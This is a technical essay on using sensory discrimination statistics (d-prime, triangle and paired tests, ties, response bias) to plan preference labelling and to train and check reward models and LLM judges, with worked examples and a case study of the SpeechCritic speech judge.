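### How many trials each question needs

The choice of question has a large effect on cost. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives a formula for the number of trials needed, based on a normal approximation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, it is

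n = [(0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the share correct by guessing and p₁ is the share correct if the difference is real. The constants come from the normal curve, for 80% power and the 5% level.

To find out whether assessors can tell which of two replies is more formulaic when d-prime is 1, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.760:

n = [(0.842 × 0.427 + 1.645 × 0.5) / 0.260]² = 4.54² ≈ 21

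To find out whether they can pick the odd one out of three, p₀ is 0.333 and p₁ is 0.418:

n = [(0.842 × 0.493 + 1.645 × 0.471) / 0.0847]² = 14.05² ≈ 198

The numerators are almost the same. The triangle test needs over nine times as many trials because a d-prime of 1 raises the share of correct answers only 8.5 percentage points above guessing, compared with 26 in the 2-AFC. Assessors also read three replies per trial instead of two, so the triangle test takes about 590 replies in total, compared with 42 for the 2-AFC.

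| d-prime | Correct in 2-AFC | Trials needed | Correct in triangle test | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 79 | 36% | About 2,700 |
| 1 | 76% | 21 | 42% | 198 |
| 2 | 92% | 7 | 60% | 20 |

Christensen recommends exact binomial calculations over this approximation, since software makes them easy. An exact calculation gives 23 trials instead of 21. It also shows that adding trials can reduce power, because the number of correct answers needed for significance can only increase by whole numbers. In Christensen's example, a triangle test with a d-prime of 0.9 has 80.2% power with 297 trials but only 77.4% with 300. Power stays above 80% only from 318 trials onward.

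Feedback questions should name the attribute whenever possible, as in "Which of these replies is more formulaic?", so that assessors can look for one thing. If they are asked only "Is there anything different about these replies?", they have to search for the difference as well as perceive it.

An unspecified test, which leaves the attribute unnamed, is still the right choice when nobody knows what the difference might be. If the company replaces the language model behind its assistant with a cheaper one and wants to know whether customers will notice, a test of formulaic openings could miss a change in warmth. An unspecified test also suits an attribute whose name means different things to different people, as with the emulsions that assessors variously called creamy, viscous and persistent.

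When assessors aren't told which quality differs, a tetrad test, in which they sort four samples into two pairs, is usually better than a triangle test. By the same formula, it needs about 56 trials to detect a d-prime of 1, although the assessor has to read four replies in each trial.

Both tests need adapting for text. A food scientist can serve two spoonfuls of the same yoghurt, but an assessor who sees the same reply twice will spot the odd one out by matching the words. The company would have to use different replies from the same version of the assistant. The noise then includes variation between replies as well as variation in perception, so d-prime will be lower than for two fixed texts.

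### One exact test

Suppose the company runs 22 triangle trials with two replies from the old version and one from the new, and assessors pick the new version's reply in 12. If they were guessing, they would get about 7 right. The p-value is the probability of getting 12 or more right by guessing:

p = Σ C(22, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(22 − k), for k from 12 to 22

where C(22, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials are correct. The term for exactly 12 is 0.021, the term for 13 is 0.008, and the rest add about 0.0035, so p is about 0.033. The result is significant at the 5% level, but with 11 correct it would not have been (p = 0.079).

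The share correct is 54.5%, which corresponds to a d-prime of 1.7. Because there were so few trials, the 90% confidence interval is very wide, from about 0.5 to 2.7. The company can conclude that the versions differ perceptibly, but it can't tell whether the difference is small or large.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that every assessor is equally likely to be right, which Christensen calls hardly ever plausible. If each assessor completes several trials, the analysis should allow for differences between assessors. *Individual differences in replicated multi-product experiments with Thurstonian mixed models* describes a way to do this for paired comparisons.

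### Why a non-significant result doesn't show that replies are alike

If only 9 of the 22 answers had been correct, that would have been weak evidence that customers won't notice the new version. In a test this small, assessors would reach the required 12 correct answers only 16% of the time even if d-prime were 1.

To show that two samples are alike, a company first decides how large a difference it would tolerate, then tests whether the true difference is smaller. Software such as the sensR package, which Christensen and Brockhoff (2023) document in *Thurstonian Models for Sensory Discrimination*, requires a limit above zero for a similarity test, because no number of trials can show that a difference is exactly zero.

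The two kinds of test check for different things, so both or neither can be significant on the same data. *sensR part2*, a course script from the Technical University of Denmark, shows this with a triangle test in which 40% of answers are correct. With 80 correct out of 200, the share is significantly above the 33% expected from guessing and significantly below a limit of 50%, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.5. People can perceive the difference, but it is smaller than the limit. With 40 correct out of 100 and a stricter limit of 47%, neither test is significant, and we can conclude only that the study was too small.

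Similarity tests often fail to show similarity when there is a small difference within the allowed limit. Christensen gives the example of 100 trials in a duo-trio test, where the assessor picks which of two samples matches a reference and a guesser is right half the time. The limit for similarity is 67% correct. The test shows similarity 96% of the time if the products are identical, but only 38% of the time if the assessors' true rate of correct answers is 60%, which is still below the limit.

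### What to do with ties

Thurstone's model assumes that assessors always choose, so in a discrimination test it is best to ask them to guess when they can't decide. The calculation already allows for guessing. The order of the samples should be random, so that a habit of choosing the first one doesn't favour any particular sample.

In preference data, a tie is useful information. It can still distort d-prime if developers handle it badly. Suppose 100 assessors compare two replies. Sixty find B more formulaic, 20 choose A, and 20 see no difference:

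| Treatment of ties | Share for B | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60 of 80, or 75% | 0.95 |
| Count each as half a choice for both replies | 70 of 100, or 70% | 0.74 |
| Model them | — | 0.77 |

The last row uses a model that Christensen and Brockhoff include in sensR. In this model, people report no difference when the gap between their two impressions is below a threshold, which is estimated along with d-prime. Dropping ties makes the difference look larger than it is because it removes the people who couldn't perceive it.

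A reward model can also learn from ties directly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained on graded answers, instead of answers forced into wins or losses, makes less confident predictions when preferences are subtle.

### Yes/no questions and response bias

Assessors apply a rubric criterion such as "Is this opening formulaic?" to one reply at a time, so their answers also depend on how readily they say yes. Sensory scientists call this tendency response bias and measure it separately from discriminability.

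Suppose the panel leader knows that 100 replies have a stock opening and 100 don't. One assessor says "formulaic" for 90 of the stock openings and 61 of the others. To get d-prime, we convert both shares to points on the normal curve and subtract, which gives 1.28 − 0.28 = 1.0. A stricter assessor says "formulaic" for 39 of the stock openings and 10 of the others, which also gives a d-prime of −0.28 − (−1.28) = 1.0.

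The two assessors are equally good at telling the openings apart, and each is right about 129 of the 200 replies. But one calls 76% of the replies formulaic and the other 25%, so they will often disagree. More practice at perceiving the attribute wouldn't help much. They need a clearer rule for how formulaic an opening must be before they label it "formulaic", or they need to compare two replies instead, which doesn't depend on that rule.

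Response bias may also explain some of the disagreement in a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), professional designers marked each image as having no, minor or major departures from the prompt. Agreement was low (alpha of 0.14 and 0.17 in two groups), and individual designers marked anywhere from 3% to 26% of images as having major departures. On over half of the images, the designers disagreed only about whether there was a minor departure or none.

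The same distinction applies to language models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) measured d-prime and response bias separately in 13 models. The type of system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, had a much larger effect on bias than on d-prime (partial eta-squared, a measure of explained variation, was 0.29 for bias and 0.08 for d-prime). The clarity of the prompt's wording affected bias (0.19) but had no significant effect on d-prime. Rewording a judge model's instructions may therefore change how often it says yes without making it better at telling replies apart, so both are worth measuring.

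### From d-prime to reward gaps

The Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models is closely related to Thurstone's. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) explains that they differ mainly in that Thurstone's model uses the normal curve and Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, which has a similar shape.

We can therefore convert d-prime into a reward gap by way of the share of choices. A d-prime of 1 gives 76% in a 2-AFC, and the reward gap that predicts 76% is

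ln(0.760 / 0.240) ≈ 1.15

The company can use this to check a reward model trained on one attribute. If assessors pick the more formulaic of two replies 76% of the time but the model's scores for them differ by 4, the model predicts 98% and is overconfident. A gap of 0.2 would mean the model has barely learned a difference that people can perceive.

The conversion assumes that the noise is the same for every pair and that the impressions of the two replies vary independently. Thurstone already doubted the second assumption. An assessor in a generous mood may rate both replies higher than usual, and when the impressions rise and fall together, their difference is easier to perceive. If their correlation is 0.5, a d-prime of 1 gives 84% correct instead of 76%, and the reward gap rises to 1.67.

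Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern in 1.8 million votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct comparisons, excluding ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. In votes between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicts. If the noise for unrelated models is uncorrelated, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the noise for versions of the same model.

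The result for versions depends on how ties are treated, and falls to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win. Related models tied more often than unrelated ones (44% of votes between versions, compared with 35%). Voters might also differ in what they value, which could produce the same pattern without correlated noise in one person's perception.

Reward models often learn from pairs of answers by the same language model, which are about as closely related as answers can be. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the same distortion might occur with these pairs, but they didn't test it. Until someone does, a company should measure d-prime on the kind of pairs it plans to label rather than assume that a figure from very different answers will apply.

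The amount of noise can also differ between judges and between replies. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) multiplies the score gap by a sensitivity for each judge model. A judge with a sensitivity near zero chooses almost at random, so its answers have little effect on the ranking. Thurstone's paper allows an ambiguous sample to have a wider spread than a clear one. Reward models that predict a spread as well as an average, such as those in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), apply the same idea.

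### How accurate a perfect model would look

D-prime also determines how well people can agree and how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose that one reply in each pair really is more formulaic, that every assessor picks it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two assessors agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If each assessor independently picks the more formulaic reply with probability p = 0.76, two assessors will give the same label with probability p² + (1 − p)² = 0.578 + 0.058, or 64%. A perfect model that always picks the more formulaic reply will match a single assessor's label 76% of the time.

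If the label is instead the majority choice of five assessors, it is correct whenever at least three of them are:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² = 0.254 + 0.400 + 0.253 ≈ 0.91

The perfect model now scores 91%, although neither the model nor the assessors have changed.

| d-prime | Reward gap | Two assessors agree | Perfect model against one label | Perfect model against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
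| 0.5 | 0.57 | 54% | 64% | 75% |
| 1 | 1.15 | 64% | 76% | 91% |
| 2 | 2.46 | 86% | 92% | Over 99% |

When d-prime is 1, a reward model with 72% accuracy is close to the ceiling for single labels but far below the ceiling for majority labels. A sixth assessor would match the majority of the other five about 71% of the time, 20 points less often than a perfect model would.

In TASTE, Zhu and colleagues report a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%. A small neural network trained on their data was 61.1% accurate, so it did worse than a designer. But if the labels are majority choices, a model could in principle do better than 74.1%.

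### When the calculation fails

*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) describes the standard form of these assumptions, in which a true label exists and two annotators disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. This is reasonable when assessors judge which of two drinks is sweeter, but assessors judging naturalness may not all be trying to report the same ranking.

Differences in taste can produce the same figures as noise. Suppose that 76% of customers always find Reply A more natural and 24% always find Reply B more natural. Two customers picked at random still agree 64% of the time, and a majority of five still favours A 91% of the time. But nobody is wrong, and a model that always picks A ignores the 24% who find B more natural. Thurstone warned that his model is safe for a group only if the group isn't "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

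Here too, repeating the comparisons can show whether people disagree because of noise or taste. They will match their own earlier choices only 64% of the time if the disagreement is entirely noise, and every time if it is entirely taste. Real results will usually fall in between.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares two groups of annotators on MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. The groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs and sometimes preferred opposite responses, yet their labels produced identical rankings of the six language models. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so matching model rankings are little evidence that the two groups order responses the same way.

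If all five assessors rely on the same misleading cue, they always agree, but their majority is still right only 76% of the time. A model that has learned the cue would score 100% against their labels, while a perfect model would score 76%.

**Pairs of different difficulty.** Developers often know only how often annotators agreed, and may want to work back to the ceiling. If every pair is equally hard, solving the agreement formula for p gives

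p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

In SpeechJudge's naturalness comparisons, two annotators agreed 69.0% of the time, so p is 81%. But the formula overestimates the ceiling when some pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose everyone agrees on half the pairs in a dataset and the other half are toss-ups. Annotators then agree 75% of the time, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. The real ceiling is 75%, because even a perfect model can match only half of the labels on the toss-ups. When difficulty varies, the ceiling for single labels lies between the agreement rate and the formula's result, so for SpeechJudge it is between 69% and 81%.

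When each pair has only a few labels, the average size of the majority overstates the ceiling. With three labels, at least two always agree, so the average majority is 75% even if everyone tosses a coin. With five labels it is still 69%. A simple remedy is to split the assessors into two groups and use one group's majority to predict the other group's individual choices. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses a related bias in estimates of how uncertain people are about the emotion in a text.

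### Which attributes and pairs deserve labels

Before buying thousands of labels, the company can run a small discrimination test for each attribute. The test needs pairs with a known right answer, which sensory scientists have because they prepare the samples themselves. The company could use reference examples one level apart on the scale, or edit a reply to change one attribute. Naturalness as a whole can't be tested this way because the only available answer is what most people chose.

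Suppose the panel makes 100 comparisons for each of two attributes, using replies one level apart:

| Attribute | Correct | d-prime | Labels per pair for a majority that is right at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulaic opening | 85 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Match of register | 60 | 0.4 | About 41 |

For formulaic opening, three labels per pair are enough. For match of register, assessors can barely perceive a difference of one level, and even with five labels per pair, the majority would be right only 68% of the time. It would be better to improve the references first, or to label only pairs that differ by two or more levels.

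The company can also use the size of the difference to decide which pairs to label. Where d-prime is 2 or more, one label is right at least 92% of the time, so extra labels add little, though the most obvious pairs are useful for checking whether assessors are paying attention. Where d-prime is close to zero, a single label is right only slightly more than half the time. The company should still include some of these pairs, with several labels each, because the reward model has to learn to give them similar scores. Most of the budget should go to the pairs in between, where people can perceive the difference but the reward model may not yet have learned it.

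Zhu and colleagues argue that such a check should be standard before anyone trains on a new preference dataset. They tested whether the designers' rankings agreed more than random rankings would, rather than calculating d-prime. All nine criteria passed, though typography and spatial accuracy had about twice as much signal as colour harmony. The designers judged each criterion on a different set of 80 prompts, so colour harmony may have had less signal because its images differed less in that quality. D-prime also depends on the particular panel and samples, so the company should measure it again when the assistant changes.

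D-primes can also reveal attributes that overlap. Linander, Christensen and colleagues propose estimating d-prime for several attributes across a set of products, then looking for attributes whose values rise and fall together (*Principal component analysis of d-prime values from sensory discrimination tests*, 2020). If the replies that differ most in warmth always differ most in register too, the company may be paying for two sets of labels that measure the same thing.

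## Training a reward model or judge on attribute scores

A panel can carefully score a few hundred replies, but training the assistant in the illustration takes scores for hundreds of thousands. The company therefore needs a model that predicts the panel's scores. It has four main options:

| Option | Input | Training loss | Output | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with an output per attribute | A prompt and a reply | Squared error on the attributes the panel scored | A score for each attribute | Thousands of scored replies, with gaps allowed | All the outputs follow one general impression |
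| A separate model per attribute | A prompt and a reply | Squared error or Bradley-Terry loss on one attribute | One score from each model | Enough labels for every attribute on its own | Attributes with few labels get weak models |
| A generative judge trained to reason before its verdict | One or two replies and the definitions | Next-word prediction on written judgements, often followed by rewards for correct verdicts | Reasons and verdicts | Thousands of written judgements, usually by another model | A convincing reason for a wrong verdict |
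| A prompted judge | Definitions, reference examples and one or two replies | None | Scores or verdicts, with or without reasons | A few hundred panel judgements for checking | Too few ties, or the same score for everything |

### Training on incomplete scores

Large datasets rarely have a score for every attribute of every reply. A model with one output per attribute can still learn from them if the loss skips the gaps. For one reply, the masked loss is

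loss = Σ m_k × (s_k − y_k)² / Σ m_k

where s_k is the model's score for attribute k and y_k is the panel's average score. The mask m_k is 1 if the panel scored that attribute and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the model gives a chat reply 2.5 for formulaic opening, 3 for match of register and 1 for repetition, on scales from 0 to 4. The panel gave it 3 for formulaic opening and 2 for repetition, but never scored register. The loss is the mean squared error over the two scored attributes, (0.25 + 1) / 2, or about 0.63. If the company had recorded the missing register score as zero, the loss would be (0.25 + 9 + 1) / 3, or about 3.4, and most of the correction would push the model's register score towards zero, a score nobody gave.

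When the panel has compared replies instead of scoring them, the Bradley-Terry loss replaces the squared error:

loss = −Σ m_k × log sigmoid(s_k(winner) − s_k(loser)) / Σ m_k

The winner can differ by attribute, so the model may learn from the same pair that Reply A is warmer and Reply B is more specific.

Even with the mask, if the panel scored warmth only in replies to angry customers, the training data doesn't show what warmth looks like in other replies. With squared error, the attributes also need a common scale, because an error of a tenth of the range produces a loss of 100 on a scale from 0 to 100 but only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 4.

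*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, describes an early model of this kind. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses on five attributes. The researchers added another dataset with ratings for quality, humour, creativity and toxicity, and trained one model to predict all nine attributes. Predicting the scores as numbers worked better than having a language model write them out.

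A model trained with squared error learns to predict the average score, which can mislead when assessors split. If half the panel gives a response 0 and half gives it 4, the best prediction is 2, a score nobody gave. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model that produces a range of plausible scores for each response. It learns by removing random noise from the scores. Their 569,000 training samples cover 19 attributes, but each sample has labels for only some of them, so a mask leaves the unlabelled attributes out of the loss.

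For responses that several people had rated for helpfulness, the model's scores matched the real spread of ratings more closely than a single fixed spread for all responses did (an average distance of 0.80 points, compared with 1.03). The results for correctness were mixed. The model's scores also often suggested disagreement where there was little. They fell into separate clusters for 38% of the responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, compared with 63% of those that had received both high and low ratings.

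### One model or several

Training a separate model for each attribute keeps the attributes apart, but each model learns only from its own attribute's labels. A shared model can use what it learns from one attribute to judge another. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) found that joint training beat separate training, although it compared them across tasks, such as judging images or videos, rather than across attributes.

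Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tried both arrangements with an attribute model and an ordinary preference model. Training the two separately and combining their scores meant running every response through two models. Because the attribute model was weak, the combined scores were also worse than the preference model alone at picking the best of many responses.

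They then trained a single model with both kinds of output, adding the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs to the squared error on attribute scores. The preference pairs and the attribute scores could come from different responses. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 40,000 preference pairs and the HelpSteer2 scores, the accuracy of the averaged attribute outputs on RewardBench rose from 66.0% to 79.9%. This result is attractive for a company with few panel scores and many old holistic choices.

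But RewardBench only tests whether a model picks the better response overall, not whether its verbosity output became better at predicting verbosity. Training on overall preferences may have made all the attribute outputs track overall quality, which would raise the benchmark score but also create a halo effect. The labels already make this more likely, since correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.85 in the original HelpSteer. A company that wants to know why a reply scored badly needs to check each output separately.

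### Judges that work from definitions

A prompted judge needs no training, so the company can give it the panel's lexicon and reference examples directly. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish analytic rubrics, which score each dimension, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. The company can use whichever format its panel used for each attribute. Speech judges can receive reference examples as recordings. One method in *AudioJudge* (2025) joins all the example clips into a single recording and places it before the clips to be judged.

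Judge models show halo effects too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 models score essays on several traits, then measured how strongly the trait scores still correlated after controlling for each essay's quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it was close to zero on one set of essays and reached 0.26 on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs.

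Adding more judge models is a poor substitute for a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent.

A generative judge can also learn from judgements with the reasoning written out. *GSRM* extracts measurements of each vowel from a recording, then trains a speech model to reason from them to a rating. *Multi-Granularity Reasoning for Image Quality Assessment via Attribute-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) rewards an image judge for ordering images correctly on each attribute as well as overall. It argues that several rewards give a steadier signal than one, but its proof assumes that attribute rewards are independent once the overall quality is fixed, an assumption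 that a halo would break.

### SpeechCritic: from 315 comparisons to more than 10,000

*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta et al., 2026) is the most complete example of scaling up a small panel. Its judge takes an English recording and two Japanese versions of it, which a dubbing team might want to compare. It gives a verdict of A, tie or B on each of five dimensions: speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artifacts (technical faults such as clicks or cut-off endings). It then picks the better version overall.

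**The human benchmark.** Twenty native Japanese speakers who understood English labeled 315 comparisons for development and 290 for testing, usually with three listeners per comparison. A randomly chosen listener matched the panel's majority on the overall verdict 85.8% of the time. That figure is inflated because each listener's own vote counts toward the majority. Agreement between any two listeners, calculated from the numbers of unanimous and split votes, was about 72%.

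Off-the-shelf models were unreliable on this task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall accuracy, but it called a tie in only 19.8% of its verdicts on individual dimensions, while the listeners did so in 55.1% of theirs.

Huo and colleagues selected from 14 acoustic measurements. For each one, they tested whether the difference between the two candidates predicted the listeners' verdicts on development comparisons that were not used for fitting. They scored the predictions by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for A, tie and B. Each F1 score combines how often that answer is right when the judge gives it with how many of the true cases the judge finds. Because all three answers count equally, a judge that always answers "tie" scores poorly.

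| Dimension | Measurement kept | Macro-F1 from answer frequencies alone | Macro-F1 with the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Similarity of the voices | 20.9% | 29.1% |
| Emotion | Difference in emotional arousal | 19.2% | 36.0% |
| Timing | Differences in duration and loudness pattern | 18.6% | 54.7% |
| Pronunciation | Errors by a speech recogniser | 26.7% | 50.6% |
| Audio artifacts | None | — | — |

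No measurement worked for audio artifacts, even though three of the candidates were well-known predictors of speech quality. One reason may be that few comparisons had a winner. In the test set, the majority of listeners called a tie on artifacts in 88% of comparisons. If the development set was similar, only about 40 of its comparisons had a winner.

**Turning measurements into probabilities.** For each dimension, a formula fitted to the listeners' verdicts converts the difference z between the candidates, in standard units, into three probabilities:

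(P(A), P(tie), P(B)) = softmax(α + β × z)

α and β each contain three fitted numbers, one per answer. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each result and divides by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose α is (0, 1, 0) and β is (1, 0, −1). When the candidates measure the same, the probabilities are 21% for A, 58% for a tie and 21% for B. When A is two units better, they become 72%, 27% and 1%. The model can therefore predict a tie when the difference is small, rather than having to pick a winner.

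Gemini then labelled 11,824 new comparisons. It received the recordings and transcripts, along with these probabilities as hints that it could overrule after listening. The prompt marked artifacts as unknown and gave no hint about the overall winner.

On the test set, the hints raised Gemini's agreement with listeners on the dimensions from 42.3% to 48.5% macro-F1, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding (95% interval 3.0 to 9.4). The average gap between Gemini's tie rate and the listeners' fell from 35.2 to 24.8 points. Overall accuracy went from 71.3% to 69.9%. This is not a detectable change, but the interval is wide, from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 4. The hints concerned only the dimensions, so an improvement in overall accuracy was unlikely.

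**Training the judge.** Huo and colleagues used these labels to train a 7-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate Gemini's written judgements, then tried two further methods. In distillation, the model writes its own judgement and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities at each word. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for correct verdicts. The table separates comparisons on which listeners largely agreed (nearly all unanimous) from those on which they split.

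| Training | Overall accuracy | High-consensus pairs | Low-consensus pairs | Dimensions (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.5% | 81.8% | 52.2% | 52.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 85.7% | 52.2% | 47.6% |
| Distillation from a larger model | 73.8% | 87.3% | 54.7% | 44.6% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 73.9% | 85.9% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Reinforcement learning after imitation improved accuracy only on pairs where the listeners agreed. Accuracy near 50% on the other pairs is weak evidence against the model, because a two-to-one vote could easily have gone the other way with different listeners. The same training lowered accuracy on the dimensions, probably because the model earned no reward for predicting ties.

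Adding more machine-made labels also stopped helping quite early. Imitation training on a fifth of the labels gave 69.0% overall accuracy, while training on all 9,797 that survived filtering gave 67.8%. When the labels contain systematic errors, a model trained on more of them learns those errors too.

For the chat assistant, the equivalent measurements might be how many archived replies open with the same sentence, or what share of the words is copied from the customer. The company would keep only the measurements that predict its own panel's verdicts. The method suits attributes with at least one decent measurement, so it would help least with the most abstract ones.

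### What written reasons add

A judge that chooses between two replies is right half the time by guessing, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards lucky ones. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked for this by comparing judge models' reasons with human annotators' critiques in HelpSteer3. Typically, 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed reasons, such as a false claim or a quibble that missed the main fault. For one small judge model the figure was 44%. Some of the reasons counted as flawed may have been valid points that the annotators didn't mention.

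Their remedy rewards a judge for giving the reasons a person gave:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the reasons don't match
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the reasons match, where λ is at most 1

Another language model extracts the main points from both critiques and calculates an F1 score for how well they overlap. The critiques count as a match if the score exceeds 0.5. Suppose an assessor criticises a chat reply for opening with a stock phrase and leaving out the delivery date. A judge that makes three points, including both of these, scores 0.8 and earns the bonus. If only one of its three points matches, it scores 0.4 and gets no bonus.

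Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the bonus for examples that had no human critique. They had to keep updating this model as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only on examples with human critiques did worse than rewarding verdicts alone, perhaps because the judge received conflicting signals.

Removing the bonus for reasons lowered a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports averages of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven published scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The bonus had a larger effect on models trained with the judge. Four AI judges preferred the answers of a model trained with the bonus-trained judge in 52% of comparisons, compared with 39% for a model trained with the verdict-only judge. The bonus also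 made the judge's critiques more specific, with more words like "incorrect" and "unrelated" and fewer like "comprehensive" and "clear".

In SpeechCritic, training on verdicts alone gave the same overall accuracy as training on verdicts with reasons (70.7%), and slightly better results on the dimensions. Each method was run only once, and the reasons came from Gemini rather than from listeners. Training on a machine's explanations may add little beyond its verdicts, while human critiques add new information.

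**Persuasive reasons for wrong verdicts.** A language model can write a fluent explanation that its verdict wasn't based on, and rewarding the verdict doesn't test whether the explanation is true. Huo and colleagues asked listeners to compare explanations from two trained judges that had reached the same overall verdict. Listeners preferred the explanation from the judge distilled from a larger model in 15 cases and the other judge's in 5. The preferred explanations were about 50% longer, but the distilled judge did worse on the individual dimensions (44.6% against 52.2%). Its advantage with listeners appeared mainly where at least one verdict was wrong.

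Reinforcement learning seemed to make the explanations more accurate. Listeners found the evidence better after training in 11 cases, worse in 1 and about the same in 16. The sample is small, though, and when listeners judged the same pair of explanations twice, their overall preference matched only 27% of the time.

Written reasons are therefore most useful as training data when they come from people and refer to something others can check. In the illustration, assessors could underline the words that led to each score and add a short comment. The company should still test the judge's verdicts separately from its explanations.

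### Checks before use

The company should measure the judge's accuracy on each attribute by comparing its outputs with panel scores held out of training. Those scores should come from different customers and preferably from a newer version of the assistant. Huo and colleagues kept all of a speaker's recordings in the same data split, so the judge was never tested on a voice from its training data. Accuracy can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. A judge that always called a tie on audio artifacts would be right 88% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 31%.

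Each output should also predict the panel's scores for its own attribute better than their scores for the other attributes. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) describes earlier work on summaries in which a judge's scores for one dimension correlated more with human scores for another dimension than with human scores for the same one. If the warmth output predicts the panel's specificity scores better than their warmth scores, it has learned the wrong attribute. Even if it predicts the warmth scores better, it may be using both attributes, so this check doesn't prove independence.

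**Tie rates.** The share of ties shows whether a judge invents differences that people don't perceive. In SpeechCritic, the rates on the test set were:

| Dimension | Listeners' majority | Gemini alone | Gemini with hints | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 52% | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| Emotion | 25% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Timing | 40% | 7% | 13% | 5% |
| Pronunciation | 70% | 21% | 47% | 73% |
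| Audio artifacts | 88% | 57% | 65% | 88% |

The trained judge, distilled from a model that had learned the task, matched the listeners' rate of ties on pronunciation and artifacts but almost never called a tie on timing. Matching the rate isn't enough, because a judge can call the right number of ties on the wrong pairs. If a model gives scores, the company can count two replies as tied when their scores differ by less than a set amount. It can choose that amount using one group of panel comparisons and test it on another.

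Pairs of replies edited to differ in a single attribute can reveal a halo in models, as they can in assessors. Replacing "Thank you for contacting us today" with "Your parcel left the depot this morning" should lower the score for formulaic opening and barely affect the score for repetition. But the new sentence is also more specific and less formal, so the panel should score some of the edited replies to confirm what changed. Some attributes, such as the relevance of a summary, are hard to isolate.

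*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to test explanations of why a reward model prefers one response to another. It adds the behaviour named in the explanation to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the first score rises and the second falls. For three reward models, explanations by GPT-4o passed 35–38% of the time, and those by models trained on the results of earlier edits passed 38–48% of the time. Most of these plausible explanations therefore failed at least one of the two tests.

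The same technique can correct a reward model that favors a superficial cue. He et al. insert the cue into the response that people rejected, check that the preferred response is still better, and train the reward model on the new pair.

A judge can give a wrong verdict because it missed the evidence or because it misused it. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tests these separately by asking a model to identify the emotion in a user's voice, then telling it the emotion and asking which reply fits. For match of register, the company could ask the judge how formal the customer's message is and whether the reply matches, then supply the panel's answer on formality and ask about the reply again. If only the second verdict is right, the judge needs better examples of formality rather than a new definition of match of register.

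## Combining attribute scores into one reward

A panel or a judge model can give each chat reply several scores, but training the assistant usually requires a single number. The company in the illustration therefore has to decide how much each attribute counts and whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

### Fitting weights to what customers prefer

Sensory scientists use statistical models to relate a trained panel's descriptions of products to how much consumers like them. *Drivers-of-Liking (DOL) for Boiled Milk among Women of Reproductive Age and Children*, a study from Ghana, used a common method called external preference mapping. The researchers used the descriptive scores to draw a map of the products, with similar products close together. They then grouped consumers by which products they liked and overlaid each group's preferences on the map.

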